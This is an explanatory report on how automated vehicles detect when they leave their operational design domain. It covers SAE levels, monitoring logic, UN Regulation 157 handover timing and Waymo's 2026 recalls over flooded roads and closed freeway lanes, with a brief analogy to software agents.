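# Recognizing exit from an operational design domain, in automated vehicles and software agents

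## What an operational design domain is and what counts as leaving it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which a manufacturer has designed a driving automation system. They can include road type, area, speed, weather, time of day, and details such as whether lane markings are visible. A car that drives well on a dry freeway may drive badly on a snow-covered side street, so a person or a system has to detect that the conditions are ending and respond before the car is in danger.

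The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. Its publisher, SAE International, is an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. SAE International first issued J3016 in 2014, and the current edition dates from April 2021. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, still relied on that edition in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). J3016 imposes no requirements. Manufacturers assign a level of automation to their own products and define the operational design domain. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level, because the level expresses what the designers intend.

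### The driving task, the domain and the fallback

The dynamic driving task, or "driving task" for short, is everything a driver does in real time to move a vehicle through traffic. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers, and signaling with lights or horn. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task for a sustained time. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is not an ADS because it performs only part of the task.

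SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, partly by who drives and partly by who performs the fallback. The fallback is the response when a serious fault occurs or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who performs the fallback | Does an ODD limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
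| 1, driver assistance | Driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | Driver | Yes |
| 2, partial automation | System steers and controls speed; driver watches the road and supervises | Driver | Yes |
| 3, conditional automation | ADS | A person ready to take over | Yes |
| 4, high automation | ADS | ADS | Yes |
| 5, full automation | ADS | ADS | No |

In one of SAE International's examples of an ODD, a vehicle drives itself only on a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. A feature has just one ODD, however many variables define it, and works as designed only while all of them meet their criteria. The vehicle is outside its ODD if any one condition fails, so the military vehicle is outside after dark even if it is still on the base and moving slowly. The limits generally reflect what the technology can do, though SAE International notes that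 revenue and risk management can also shape them. An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, but only evidence can establish its reliable range, the conditions in which it performs well enough.

An exit from an operational design domain (ODD) occurs when current conditions stop meeting the ODD. The moment can be hard to pinpoint because rain and lane markings can change from one second to the next. SAE International does not count every passing change as an exit, and leaves it to the automated driving system (ADS) to determine when a change calls for a fallback. Its example is a Level 3 highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. The lines fade briefly, and the car continues using a digital map, its other sensors and the vehicle ahead. When the lines later fade for longer, the ADS alerts the person in the driver's seat. Under a strict reading, the car was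 outside its ODD when the lines first faded. In practice, short lapses are tolerated, but SAE International gives no figure for how long they may last.

That alert, called a request to intervene, is a signal from a Level 3 ADS that the person in reserve should promptly perform the fallback. The person may do this by driving on by hand. When an ADS performs the fallback itself, the vehicle ends in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may pull onto the shoulder, or stop in its lane if it can do no better. It may also spend a short time outside its ODD on the way there, because pulling over takes time.

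### Who must detect an exit

At Level 2, the driver is responsible for recognizing an exit from the operational design domain. The driver supervises the system throughout and decides when it is appropriate to switch it on and off.

At Level 3 the ADS takes over this work. It should refuse to engage outside its ODD, determine whether the vehicle is about to cross a limit, and issue the request to intervene early enough for a person to respond. It then keeps driving for at least several seconds. Before the request, the person need not watch the road but must be able to react to an alert. A Level 4 ADS must also detect these limits, but it cannot count on anyone to take over. It may prompt a passenger to resume driving as a freeway ends, and if the passenger is asleep, it has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition alone. An undetected exit is dangerous at both levels because the ADS gives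 no alert, so the people in the car have no reason to look up.

A crash near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016, raised the public question of whether drivers can do this job at Level 2. A Tesla Model S traveling at 74 mph struck the side of a truck that was turning left across the highway, killing the car's driver, who had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, and elsewhere in the manual this was explained to mean roads with entry and exit ramps. The road at Williston had four lanes and a median, but other roads crossed it at ground level. The car still allowed the driver to use Autopilot there, at any set speed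 up to 90 mph.

The investigators distinguished hard constraints, which the car enforced, from soft constraints, which Tesla only wrote down. The seat belt was a hard constraint, because Autopilot would not start without it. The type of road was a soft constraint. The car used GPS, commercial road data and a camera that read speed signs to work out what kind of road it was on, but it did not enforce this part of the boundary. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers of Level 2 cars build in safeguards that limit the systems to "those conditions for which they were designed". It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to develop a way of verifying that they had done so.

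NHTSA (2020) declined. It replied that operating conditions vary in many ways, including speed, weather, light, traffic and the state of the road, and that Level 2 systems differ widely and change with software updates. It added that a system that works only on mapped roads would be hard to test on a closed track, and that a Level 2 system by definition relies on a fully attentive driver to manage operating conditions. The last argument is the weakest. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* cites decades of research across industries showing that people monitor automation poorly, and the Williston driver fits that pattern. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of his last trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, added that few owners read the manual and that the road at Williston was arguably a "highway"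 anyway. NHTSA's practical objections are stronger, but they concern a single test for every condition and every system, and they apply less to a car that enforces the one limit it can already detect.

The NTSB has no regulatory authority, so it could not compel anyone to follow its recommendations. Four years later, Tesla had still not officially responded to them, according to Insurance Journal (2021). Ford later restricted the hands-free mode of its own Level 2 system, BlueCruise, to certain mapped, limited-access highways. Even so, in early 2024, Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. Both cars were on interstates, the kind of road for which Ford had approved the mode. The NTSB reports that above 65 mph, the cruise control in these cars does not slow for a stationary vehicle even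 when it detects one, a choice Ford made to avoid sudden braking for bridges and signs. Restricting the road type prevented one kind of misuse but did not remove this hazard from the permitted roads.

### Exits, faults and hard events

A vehicle can be unable to continue as before for reasons unrelated to its operational design domain, and SAE International's examples help distinguish these cases from leaving the domain.

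A Level 3 feature designed to drive only in dense freeway traffic leaves its operational design domain (ODD) when the traffic clears. The automated driving system (ADS) then issues a request to intervene, even though nothing in the car has failed.

A system fault occurs in the car itself, while the road stays the same. If a radar sensor on a Level 3 car fails and the ADS can no longer reliably detect objects ahead, the ADS again issues a request to intervene and slows down while it waits for the person to take over. An onlooker could easily confuse a fault with an exit because the visible response is nearly the same. But a car finds a fault by checking its own components, and even a perfect check of them would not detect the end of a traffic jam.

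A vehicle can meet a difficult event and still remain inside its operational design domain (ODD). For example, a Level 4 vehicle may come upon unannounced roadworks within its ODD and be unable to work out a way around them. It contacts a person working remotely, who supplies a new path, and the vehicle follows it and completes the trip without a fallback. SAE International also counts responses to urgent, safety-critical events as part of normal operation, so a pedestrian stepping out in front of the car does not take it out of its ODD.

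The same roadworks could be an exit for another car. SAE International elsewhere describes a freeway feature whose ODD requires good lane markings and a road that is not under construction, so a car using it would leave the ODD at the first row of cones. Whether an event is an exit therefore depends on how the manufacturer defined the domain as well as on what happens on the road. With a wider domain, the system has fewer exits to detect but more difficult events to handle.

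### Waymo's domain in California

Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service, has a very wide operational design domain. The company's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* sets out the domain as California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved it on November 21, 2025.

Waymo's operational design domain includes freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours. It also includes any rain or fog, though the cars tend to drive more slowly as conditions worsen. The only weather exclusion is for "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway", when Waymo does not currently allow driverless operation. This exclusion applies only to driverless trips, so it does not rule out a car with a trained driver on board. Waymo marks the domain's area on a map and carries out a validation process in each new place before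 starting driverless service there.

Most of these items set no limit that a car could cross. For example, a car cannot leave the domain by turning onto the wrong kind of road if every kind is allowed. The two remaining limits are the boundary of the mapped area and widespread snow accumulation. The car can detect the first by comparing its position with the map. The second is harder to detect because Waymo doesn't specify the depth of snow or the share of the road surface at which accumulation becomes "widespread", so it is a matter of degree.

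Waymo also sets tighter limits, which it calls operating parameters. It may change them at any time for some or all of its cars, for instance to avoid certain road features or restrict driving at certain hours or in certain weather. The statement does not list the current parameters. If a car meets conditions outside the applicable parameters, the ADS "is designed to be capable of achieving a minimal risk condition". If a trained driver is on board, the ADS also alerts the driver, who may take over and continue the trip.

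That sentence describes a capability but doesn't state how often the cars detect such conditions, and a car that fails to detect them won't use the capability. Waymo's 2026 recalls are relevant to a separate question, which is whether the cars drive reliably throughout such a wide domain.

### Software agents

Software agents have similar limits. These are AI models that pursue tasks on a computer by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. Given a bug report, for example, an agent may search a codebase, open the files that look relevant, edit one, run the tests, read the error messages and edit again. Other agents work through a web browser, filling in forms or placing orders. The company that deploys an agent usually intends it for certain kinds of request, as a carmaker intends its system for certain kinds of road, but users can type whatever they like, and a browser can open almost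 any page. Can an agent detect that a request, task, website or codebase is beyond what it handles reliably, early enough to stop or ask for help, as a Level 4 car should at the edge of its domain? Or must the person supervising it notice, as at Level 2?

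## How a vehicle checks whether its conditions still hold

A car detects the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) by measuring the conditions around it and comparing them with those its manufacturer allows. The comparison takes a few lines of logic. Measuring rain or grip, or detecting the start of a construction zone, is much harder, and the car has to do it early enough for a person to take over or the car to stop.

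### Domain membership as a logical test

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) expresses the comparison mathematically and separates three ideas that engineers often confuse. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of values that the relevant features of the surroundings can take. If only two features matter, the type of road (motorway, regional or rural) and whether a pedestrian is on it, the operational domain has six members. The ODD is the subset in which engineers designed the system to operate safely. For a system that needs a motorway with no pedestrians, that subset has one member. The current operational domain, or "current conditions", is the one combination that the car's sensors measure at that moment.

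Features such as speed and rainfall vary continuously, so engineers can't list every combination. Instead, they write a specification made of short statements, each comparing one feature with a permitted value. Shakeri's example has three: the road type is motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. Current conditions fall within the ODD exactly when all three are true. The vehicle monitors this by re-evaluating the whole specification as the measurements change.

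Whether a vehicle detects an exit depends on which feature the engineers choose to check. Shakeri's second condition, as worded, covers motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", but the formula checks whether a pedestrian is present. A map can show whether a road bans pedestrians, and that seldom changes, whereas someone can walk onto the road within a second. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without driver input, uses the ban. It also requires the car, at speeds up to 60 km/h, to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. A person on the carriageway is therefore a difficult event inside the domain under the regulation, but causes an ODD exit under Shakeri's formula.

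A specification may also leave out a feature. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an omitted feature can take any value, so a specification that doesn't mention road type admits all roads. Waymo's weather rule works this way, excluding only widespread snow and ice. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) prefer a restrictive definition, in which the domain includes only what the specification lists. This is safer when engineers forget a hazard, because the omission shrinks the domain instead of enlarging it, but it makes the list much longer.

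Neither approach explains how to build the monitor. ISO 34503, the international standard for describing a domain, sorts features into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, report that the standard also calls for a minimal risk maneuver or a handover when the vehicle reaches the border of the domain. But Skoglund and colleagues note that guidance on connecting such descriptions to real-time monitoring is still limited. Shakeri also leaves open how to allow for measurement error and how long a statement may be false before that counts as an exit.

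### What measures each condition

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through the safety case for self-driving trucks that run between freight hubs. The truck has to determine the correct value of each condition, classify the combination correctly as inside or outside the domain, and then carry out a minimal risk maneuver if it is outside. An error in a value, such as rainfall, carries through to the later steps even if their logic is correct.

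A vehicle may need many kinds of measurement to check a single domain. Shakeri (2024), in *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles*, listed the conditions for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz: heavy traffic on an Autobahn with at least two lanes, no tunnels, visible lane markings and a speed of no more than 60 km/h. The car would prompt the driver to take over in heavy rain, heavy fog, snowstorms or construction sites.

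Satellite positioning and a stored map can establish the type of road, the number of lanes, the distance to the next tunnel and whether the vehicle is inside its geofence, the boundary of a permitted area. Location is the easiest condition to check, but a small position error can put the vehicle on the wrong road where a service road runs beside a motorway, and the map can be out of date. A clock can check limits on the time of day and, combined with the vehicle's position, give the time of sunset. It can't detect that a storm has made the afternoon dark, so a vehicle restricted to daylight also needs a light sensor or a camera.

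Weather is harder to check, because a weather feed covers the road ahead only coarsely, while the car's own sensors measure the conditions it is already in. *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how a car could turn a rainfall figure into a maximum speed. In its model, rain leaves a film of water on the road, which reduces grip, and shortens the range of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The model estimates the depth of the film from the rain's intensity and the slope of the road, and then the friction coefficient, which falls from about 0.61 with no film toward 0.4 as the water deepens. It then calculates the speed at which the car could just stop for a stationary vehicle at the edge of the lidar's range. The maximum speed is the lowest of that speed, the speed at which the tires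 would start to ride up on the water, and the legal limit.

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the car needs half a second to respond and does not accelerate in that time. With a lidar range of 150 m and a friction coefficient of 0.61, it could drive at up to 142 km/h and still stop in time. If rain cuts the range to 100 m and the coefficient to 0.4, the limit drops to 94 km/h. Speed is the only condition in Shakeri's three-part example that the car controls directly, so it can respond to worsening rain by slowing down and may never have to hand over control.

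Yu and colleagues tested their method in simulation, and it needs an accurate rainfall figure as input. They cite earlier work that estimates rainfall from the lidar's own returns. Their grip estimate is also indirect, because it comes from a formula about water. The tires' actual grip becomes apparent only during braking or steering, so a car may not detect ice until it is already on it.

A vehicle relies on its perception software, which interprets camera, radar and lidar data, to check for construction zones, lane markings and traffic density. Yu and colleagues also use lidar to look for road damage. Their software fits a flat plane to the lidar points from the road surface, groups the points that lie too far from the plane, and simulates how the car's suspension would react to driving over them. It uses the result to recommend a lane and speed.

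The United Nations regulation requires the system to check its sensors continuously, both for failures and for performance. For example, it suggests checking performance by confirming that, after each start, the system has detected at least one object as far away as its declared range. A misaligned radar might pass an electrical test but fail this one.

All these checks concern conditions that a person could describe in words. But the cameras' software learned from a set of images, and the limits of that set don't follow any such description. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-guided aircraft landing, notes that the boundaries of the whole system's domain do not always match the boundaries of the data. Every stated condition can hold while a car's camera records an image unlike any in the training set. Engineers address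 this problem separately, with statistical novelty scores.

### Unknown values and values near the limit

Shakeri's test returns either true or false. A working monitor also needs "unknown", because a dirty camera may give no result for the lane markings. If any statement is false, the car is outside its domain, and if all are true, it is inside. If none is false but at least one is unknown, the result is unknown, and the cautious policy is to treat it as an exit unless a fresh measurement arrives within a set time. Without that limit, the car could rely on an old reading indefinitely.

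UN Regulation No. 157 applies this policy to the driver, whose readiness to take over is one of the conditions for the system to run. It counts the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls, have each confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds. When the confirmations expire, the car warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must demand that the driver take over. The rule for changing lanes is stricter. If the sensors detect nothing approaching in the next lane, the car must still plan for a vehicle at the edge of the rear sensors' range, traveling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

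Such caution causes more needless handovers, and it does not help with features the car cannot measure. In Shakeri's example, a car has no smoke detector, so the amount of smoke is always unknown. The manufacturer must show that the system copes with any amount of smoke, or find a substitute the car can measure, such as how far the cameras can see.

Readings close to a limit cause a different problem. Suppose a system may operate only when visibility is at least 150 m, and patchy fog makes the reading vary between 145 m and 155 m. With a single threshold, the system would leave and re-enter its domain every few seconds, telling the driver to take over and then offering to drive again. The usual remedy, called hysteresis, is to use two thresholds. The car might hand over at 150 m and offer to resume only once visibility exceeds 200 m. The handover threshold also needs a margin for measurement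 error. If the reading can be 20 m too high, the car should hand over when it reads 170 m.

A manufacturer could also require a reading to persist for a few seconds before the monitor acts on it. This delay is only an inconvenience when the vehicle is re-entering the domain. When the vehicle is leaving, the delay means driving on in bad conditions, which is acceptable only if other information makes up for the unreliable reading, as the map and the vehicle ahead do in SAE International's example of briefly faded lane lines. Regulation No. 157 prevents one kind of flickering by allowing only a deliberate action by the driver to switch the system on. It also requires the system to stay off until the next engine start once it has brought the car to a stop by itself.

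### Shrinking the domain while driving

A fixed specification is written for a car in full working order. Colwell (2018), in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that the car keep a version of its domain in memory and update it to match what the system can still do. In Shakeri's terms, a failure adds a statement to the specification. Because "and" joins the statements, adding one can only shrink the domain or leave it unchanged.

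A fault can narrow the conditions in which a car may drive without ending the trip. Suppose a car loses its long-range radar and its cameras can support driving only in daylight below 80 km/h. On a sunny afternoon at 70 km/h, the car is still within these narrower limits and can continue. At 100 km/h, it can return to them by slowing down. At night, it is outside them at any speed and has to begin a fallback, even though nothing on the road has changed.

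Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept on the University of Waterloo's automated research vehicle. This is evidence that engineers can build it, but much weaker evidence that it is safe in traffic, which depends on whether the reduced limits are right for each combination of failures. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a later shift in the same direction, from treating the domain as a static description toward using it for monitoring and fallback decisions during driving. It reviews a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that the timing of the final maneuver and the way the car stops both affect safety after a fault.

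Weather can shrink the margins too, even when every part works. Fraunhofer, the German research organization, uses the following-distance rule that German drivers learn, which is half the speedometer reading in meters, or 55 m at 110 km/h. When rain starts, a safe gap can become too short without either car changing speed. Fraunhofer researchers derived two thresholds for this situation. One concerns whether the car can still brake hard enough if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop, and the other concerns how long the car will need to restore a safe gap. Together they determine whether the car may continue or must perform a minimal risk maneuver.

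### Planned and unplanned events in Regulation No. 157

The United Nations regulation turns these ideas into requirements. The version that took effect in January 2023 covers speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. An earlier version only covered speeds up to 60 km/h. According to the Council of the EU, the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules had further amendments on its agenda for June 2026, so some details may have changed.

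The regulation requires the system to recognize every situation in which it must return control to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation. If the road, the environment, the driver or the system itself stops meeting one of the conditions for switching the system on, the system must generally issue a transition demand (SAE International's term is "request to intervene") at once.

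The timing of the demand depends on the event. A planned event, such as reaching the point where the route leaves the motorway, is already in the car's data beforehand, for example from when the driver switches the system on. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver never responds. An unplanned event can't be located in advance but is very likely to happen sooner or later. The regulation lists road construction, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The system must issue the demand when it detects such an event, and the regulation sets no minimum distance.

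The sequence after that is the same. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and suspends any film or game on its built-in displays. It keeps driving and may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it. The warning escalates within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk maneuver, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights, normally aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², and heads for the stopping place with the least risk under the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder, and any system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get to a better place. After a severe failure, the car may begin the maneuver immediately.

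Stopping does not necessarily make a car safe. Earlier work that shares several authors with the teleoperation paper simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under that work's assumptions, this response counted as unsafe.

### Ten seconds of warning at 110 km/h

The regulation's figures determine how far ahead a car has to know about a planned event. At a constant speed *v*, the car covers *v* × 10 s during the warning, then *v*² / (2 × 4 m/s²) while braking to a stop at a steady 4 m/s². At 110 km/h (30.6 m/s), it covers about 306 m during the warning and another 117 m while braking.

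| Speed | Ten seconds of warning | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 110 km/h | 306 m | 117 m | 422 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

(The totals are rounded after adding.) At 110 km/h the sequence lasts almost 18 seconds, and the car covers three-quarters of the distance before it starts its final braking. These are close to the shortest distances that the rules allow for a car that holds its speed throughout the warning, since gentler braking or a longer wait would add to them. A lane change, which normally cannot start until three seconds into the maneuver, may also add to them. Rain leaves less grip in reserve. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, the low end of Yu and colleagues' formula, the tires can slow the car at about 3.9 m/s² at most, so the planned braking would use all the available grip.

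A map can easily cover the road 422 m ahead, but sensors may not detect things that far away. If the cameras on a car travelling at 110 km/h first recognize a row of cones at 150 m, the car reaches them in 4.9 seconds, about half of the minimum warning. The regulation requires that the car be able to stop for a blocked lane and ties its maximum speed to its sensors' detection range, but neither rule requires a range of 422 m.

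A car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² throughout the ten-second warning and then at 4 m/s² stops in about 220 m, roughly half the distance it would need without slowing early. Even so, it would pass the first cones before it stopped. The system must therefore be able to drive safely for a short distance in conditions that have just triggered a handover, so the limit that triggers the handover has to lie well inside the limit of what the car can handle.

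### Rules adopted in 2026

On June 24, 2026, the same UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. Manufacturers must describe their system's ODD, including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a law firm's summary of the draft (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). They must also monitor how their vehicles perform after sale and install equipment that records safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026).

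The timing of a handover is still under negotiation. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists papers that governments submitted for an October 2026 meeting. In one of them, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council argue that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They propose letting a car tell the person to get ready without starting the formal procedure. For a driver reading email at 110 km/h, a notice half a minute before the demand would help more than any refinement of the demand itself. In another paper, the group asks that the car go straight to its fallback when there is too little time for a transition. A British paper sets out open questions about how a trip ends, including because of an ODD exit, and about what the car should record afterward.

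China takes a similar approach in a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, published on July 30, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person expected to take over from a Level 3 system fails to do so, the car must perform a minimal risk maneuver and be able to change lanes as part of it.

### Exits that a car can announce in time

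Exits at fixed places or times are easy to anticipate. A car with a correct map and clock has far more than 422 m of notice before a motorway junction, a tunnel, the edge of a geofence or sunset. The remaining risk is an error in the data. If a road has changed since the last map update, a planned event becomes an unplanned one, and the car has only its sensors to detect it.

Gradual changes, such as steady rain or fog that thickens over several kilometers, can also give enough notice if the monitor follows the trend and the car slows as conditions worsen. A car that enters a dense fog bank at full speed gets almost no notice unless a weather feed or another vehicle has already reported the fog.

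A construction zone could be either a planned or an unplanned exit from the domain. The car can plan for it if the road authority or an earlier car has reported it. Otherwise, the car has only the few seconds of warning that its sensors provide. Some operators would have a remote driver guide the car through, but Brettin and colleagues point out that the connection could fail halfway. The remote driver could then no longer control the car, and the automated system would be outside its own domain, so neither could be relied on to bring the car to a safe stop. They propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk maneuver by itself, using a system built for that purpose. Such a car would not enter the construction zone unless it could stop safely inside it.

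A car cannot anticipate a load falling from a truck or a sensor failing without warning. It can only respond as the event happens, with whatever abilities it still has, and a request for the driver to take over is little more than an explanation of what the car is already doing.

Exits that the car fails to detect are worse than those it detects, because it gives no warning. The check can miss an exit when the specification omits a relevant feature, or when a sensor gives a wrong value with high confidence. It then returns "inside", and the car keeps driving.

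## Declared conditions and actual reliability

A monitor with accurate sensors and correct logic can still let a car keep driving in conditions the car handles badly, if the manufacturer has permitted those conditions. Waymo's cars encountered two such conditions in 2026, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. The company's filings record what it had declared and what it allowed its cars to do from month to month, and the incidents show how the cars drove.

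### Declared domain, approved scope and reliable range

The declared domain is the operational design domain (ODD) as the manufacturer describes it in writing. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the declaration.

The approved scope is the set of conditions in which the operator currently lets its cars drive. It corresponds to the operating parameters in Waymo's California filing. Waymo can narrow this scope within a day and widen it again without amending the declared domain, but the scope should always lie inside that domain.

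The reliable range is the set of conditions in which the car actually performs well enough. More exactly, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the car acceptably handles an encounter with conditions *x*, and let *s* be the required standard, say 99.9%. The reliable range contains every *x* for which *p*(*x*) is at least *s*. Someone has to choose the standard and decide what "acceptably" means. For example, entering a closed lane without hitting anyone is acceptable if only crashes count as failures, but not if any entry does. Engineers also have to estimate *p*(*x*) from tests, simulation and service, and their estimates are weakest for conditions the cars have rarely encountered.

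A condition can lie inside or outside the declared domain and, separately, inside or outside the reliable range, which gives four combinations.

| | Inside the reliable range | Outside the reliable range |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the declared domain** | The car drives well. Example: a dry city street. | The car drives on, badly, and gives no warning. Example: a closed freeway lane in 2026. |
| **Outside the declared domain** | The car stops or refuses to start, although it would have coped. Example: an ordinary street one block beyond the mapped area. | The car detects the exit and performs a fallback. Example: probably, a road under widespread snow. |

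Refusing trips that a car could drive reliably loses the operator money and inconveniences passengers. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable to new environments", so its cars could probably drive reliably on many streets outside its map. Waymo accepts these drawbacks until it has validated a new area.

Driving on is dangerous when the conditions are permitted but the car is unreliable in them, and a monitor of declared conditions cannot detect this. If the specification does not mention closed lanes, the monitor gives the same result whether the lane is open or closed. Better sensors would not change that result, and "inside" is correct because the car has not left its ODD.

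Adding a condition such as "no closed lane ahead" to the domain's definition has limited value, because the car's own perception software has to evaluate it. If that software fails to recognize the cones, the same failure that makes the car drive badly also makes the monitor treat the lane as open. An outside source, such as a road authority's list of closures, does not share that weakness.

### The flooded road

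On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, where the water was too deep to cross. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on May 6. This happened in San Antonio, Texas, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), so Waymo's California declaration does not formally apply, though that declaration includes all rain.

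The car's perception worked well enough to detect a possible danger, but its response was wrong. Waymo described the defect as a tendency, on higher-speed roads, to slow but not stop for a lane that might be impassable. Slowing is sensible for a shallow puddle, but this water could have made the car lose control. The defect affected all 3,791 cars in the recall because they used the same driving system.

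Waymo changed the approved scope on the day of the event, four days before its Safety Board decided on a recall. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. This kept the cars away from roads where they might meet water, so they did not need to get better at judging it. The restriction also excludes many roads that stay passable, and it depends on the forecast and the map being right. It would not prevent a car from meeting water from a burst main on a dry day. Waymo presented the restriction as an interim remedy, and when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11, it asked for an amended report describing the final one.

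### Closed freeway lanes, April to June

The construction-zone failures began nine days before the flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the version Waymo submitted on July 2, lists one event on April 11 and five on April 19, all in Phoenix. In each, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone that the road authority had planned. A map with current closures could have warned the cars before they reached the ramp, which would have made each closure a planned event of the kind that UN Regulation No. 157 describes.

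Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how well the cars recognized and responded to closures. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off freeway lanes and into active roadworks. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Waymo said that in the May events some cars may have failed to recognize the work zone, and/or some may have recognized it but put more weight on avoiding another hazard on the freeway. It did not say how many of the seven cars each cause affected. The first problem calls for better perception or outside information, and the second for a different ranking of hazards. A simple rule, such as "never enter a closed lane to avoid slow traffic", could help with the second immediately. Neither failure would have triggered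 an ODD exit, because Waymo's domain includes freeways and does not exclude construction.

The numbers also reflect the fact that Waymo's cars run the same software. If the software handles one kind of closure unreliably, every car that meets that kind of closure has the same weakness, and several cars can make the same mistake in a day. Human drivers who misread cones mostly do so independently of one another.

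On June 8 the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. The software improved recognition of freeway construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo reported that freeway driving began to resume on June 25, while *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29. The earlier date may refer to limited operation and the later one to passenger trips.

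The declared domain did not change during this period. Waymo's descriptions of road types, speeds, weather and hours date from an application that the DMV approved on March 17, 2025, and they were still in effect in August 2026. On August 14, two months after the second recall, California Public Utilities Commission staff approved a passenger safety plan that Waymo had submitted for its larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

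### October and November

The new software did not end the incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In one case, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to November 5, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, puts it in the previous week, which better fits the three events of November 9.

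In early November, another Waymo car met a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, a highway patrol car weaves across the lanes with its lights on to slow the traffic behind it, usually so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the officer blocked it. The June software had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles where the car detected a possible construction zone, but a traffic break can start on an open freeway without cones and isn't recorded on any map.

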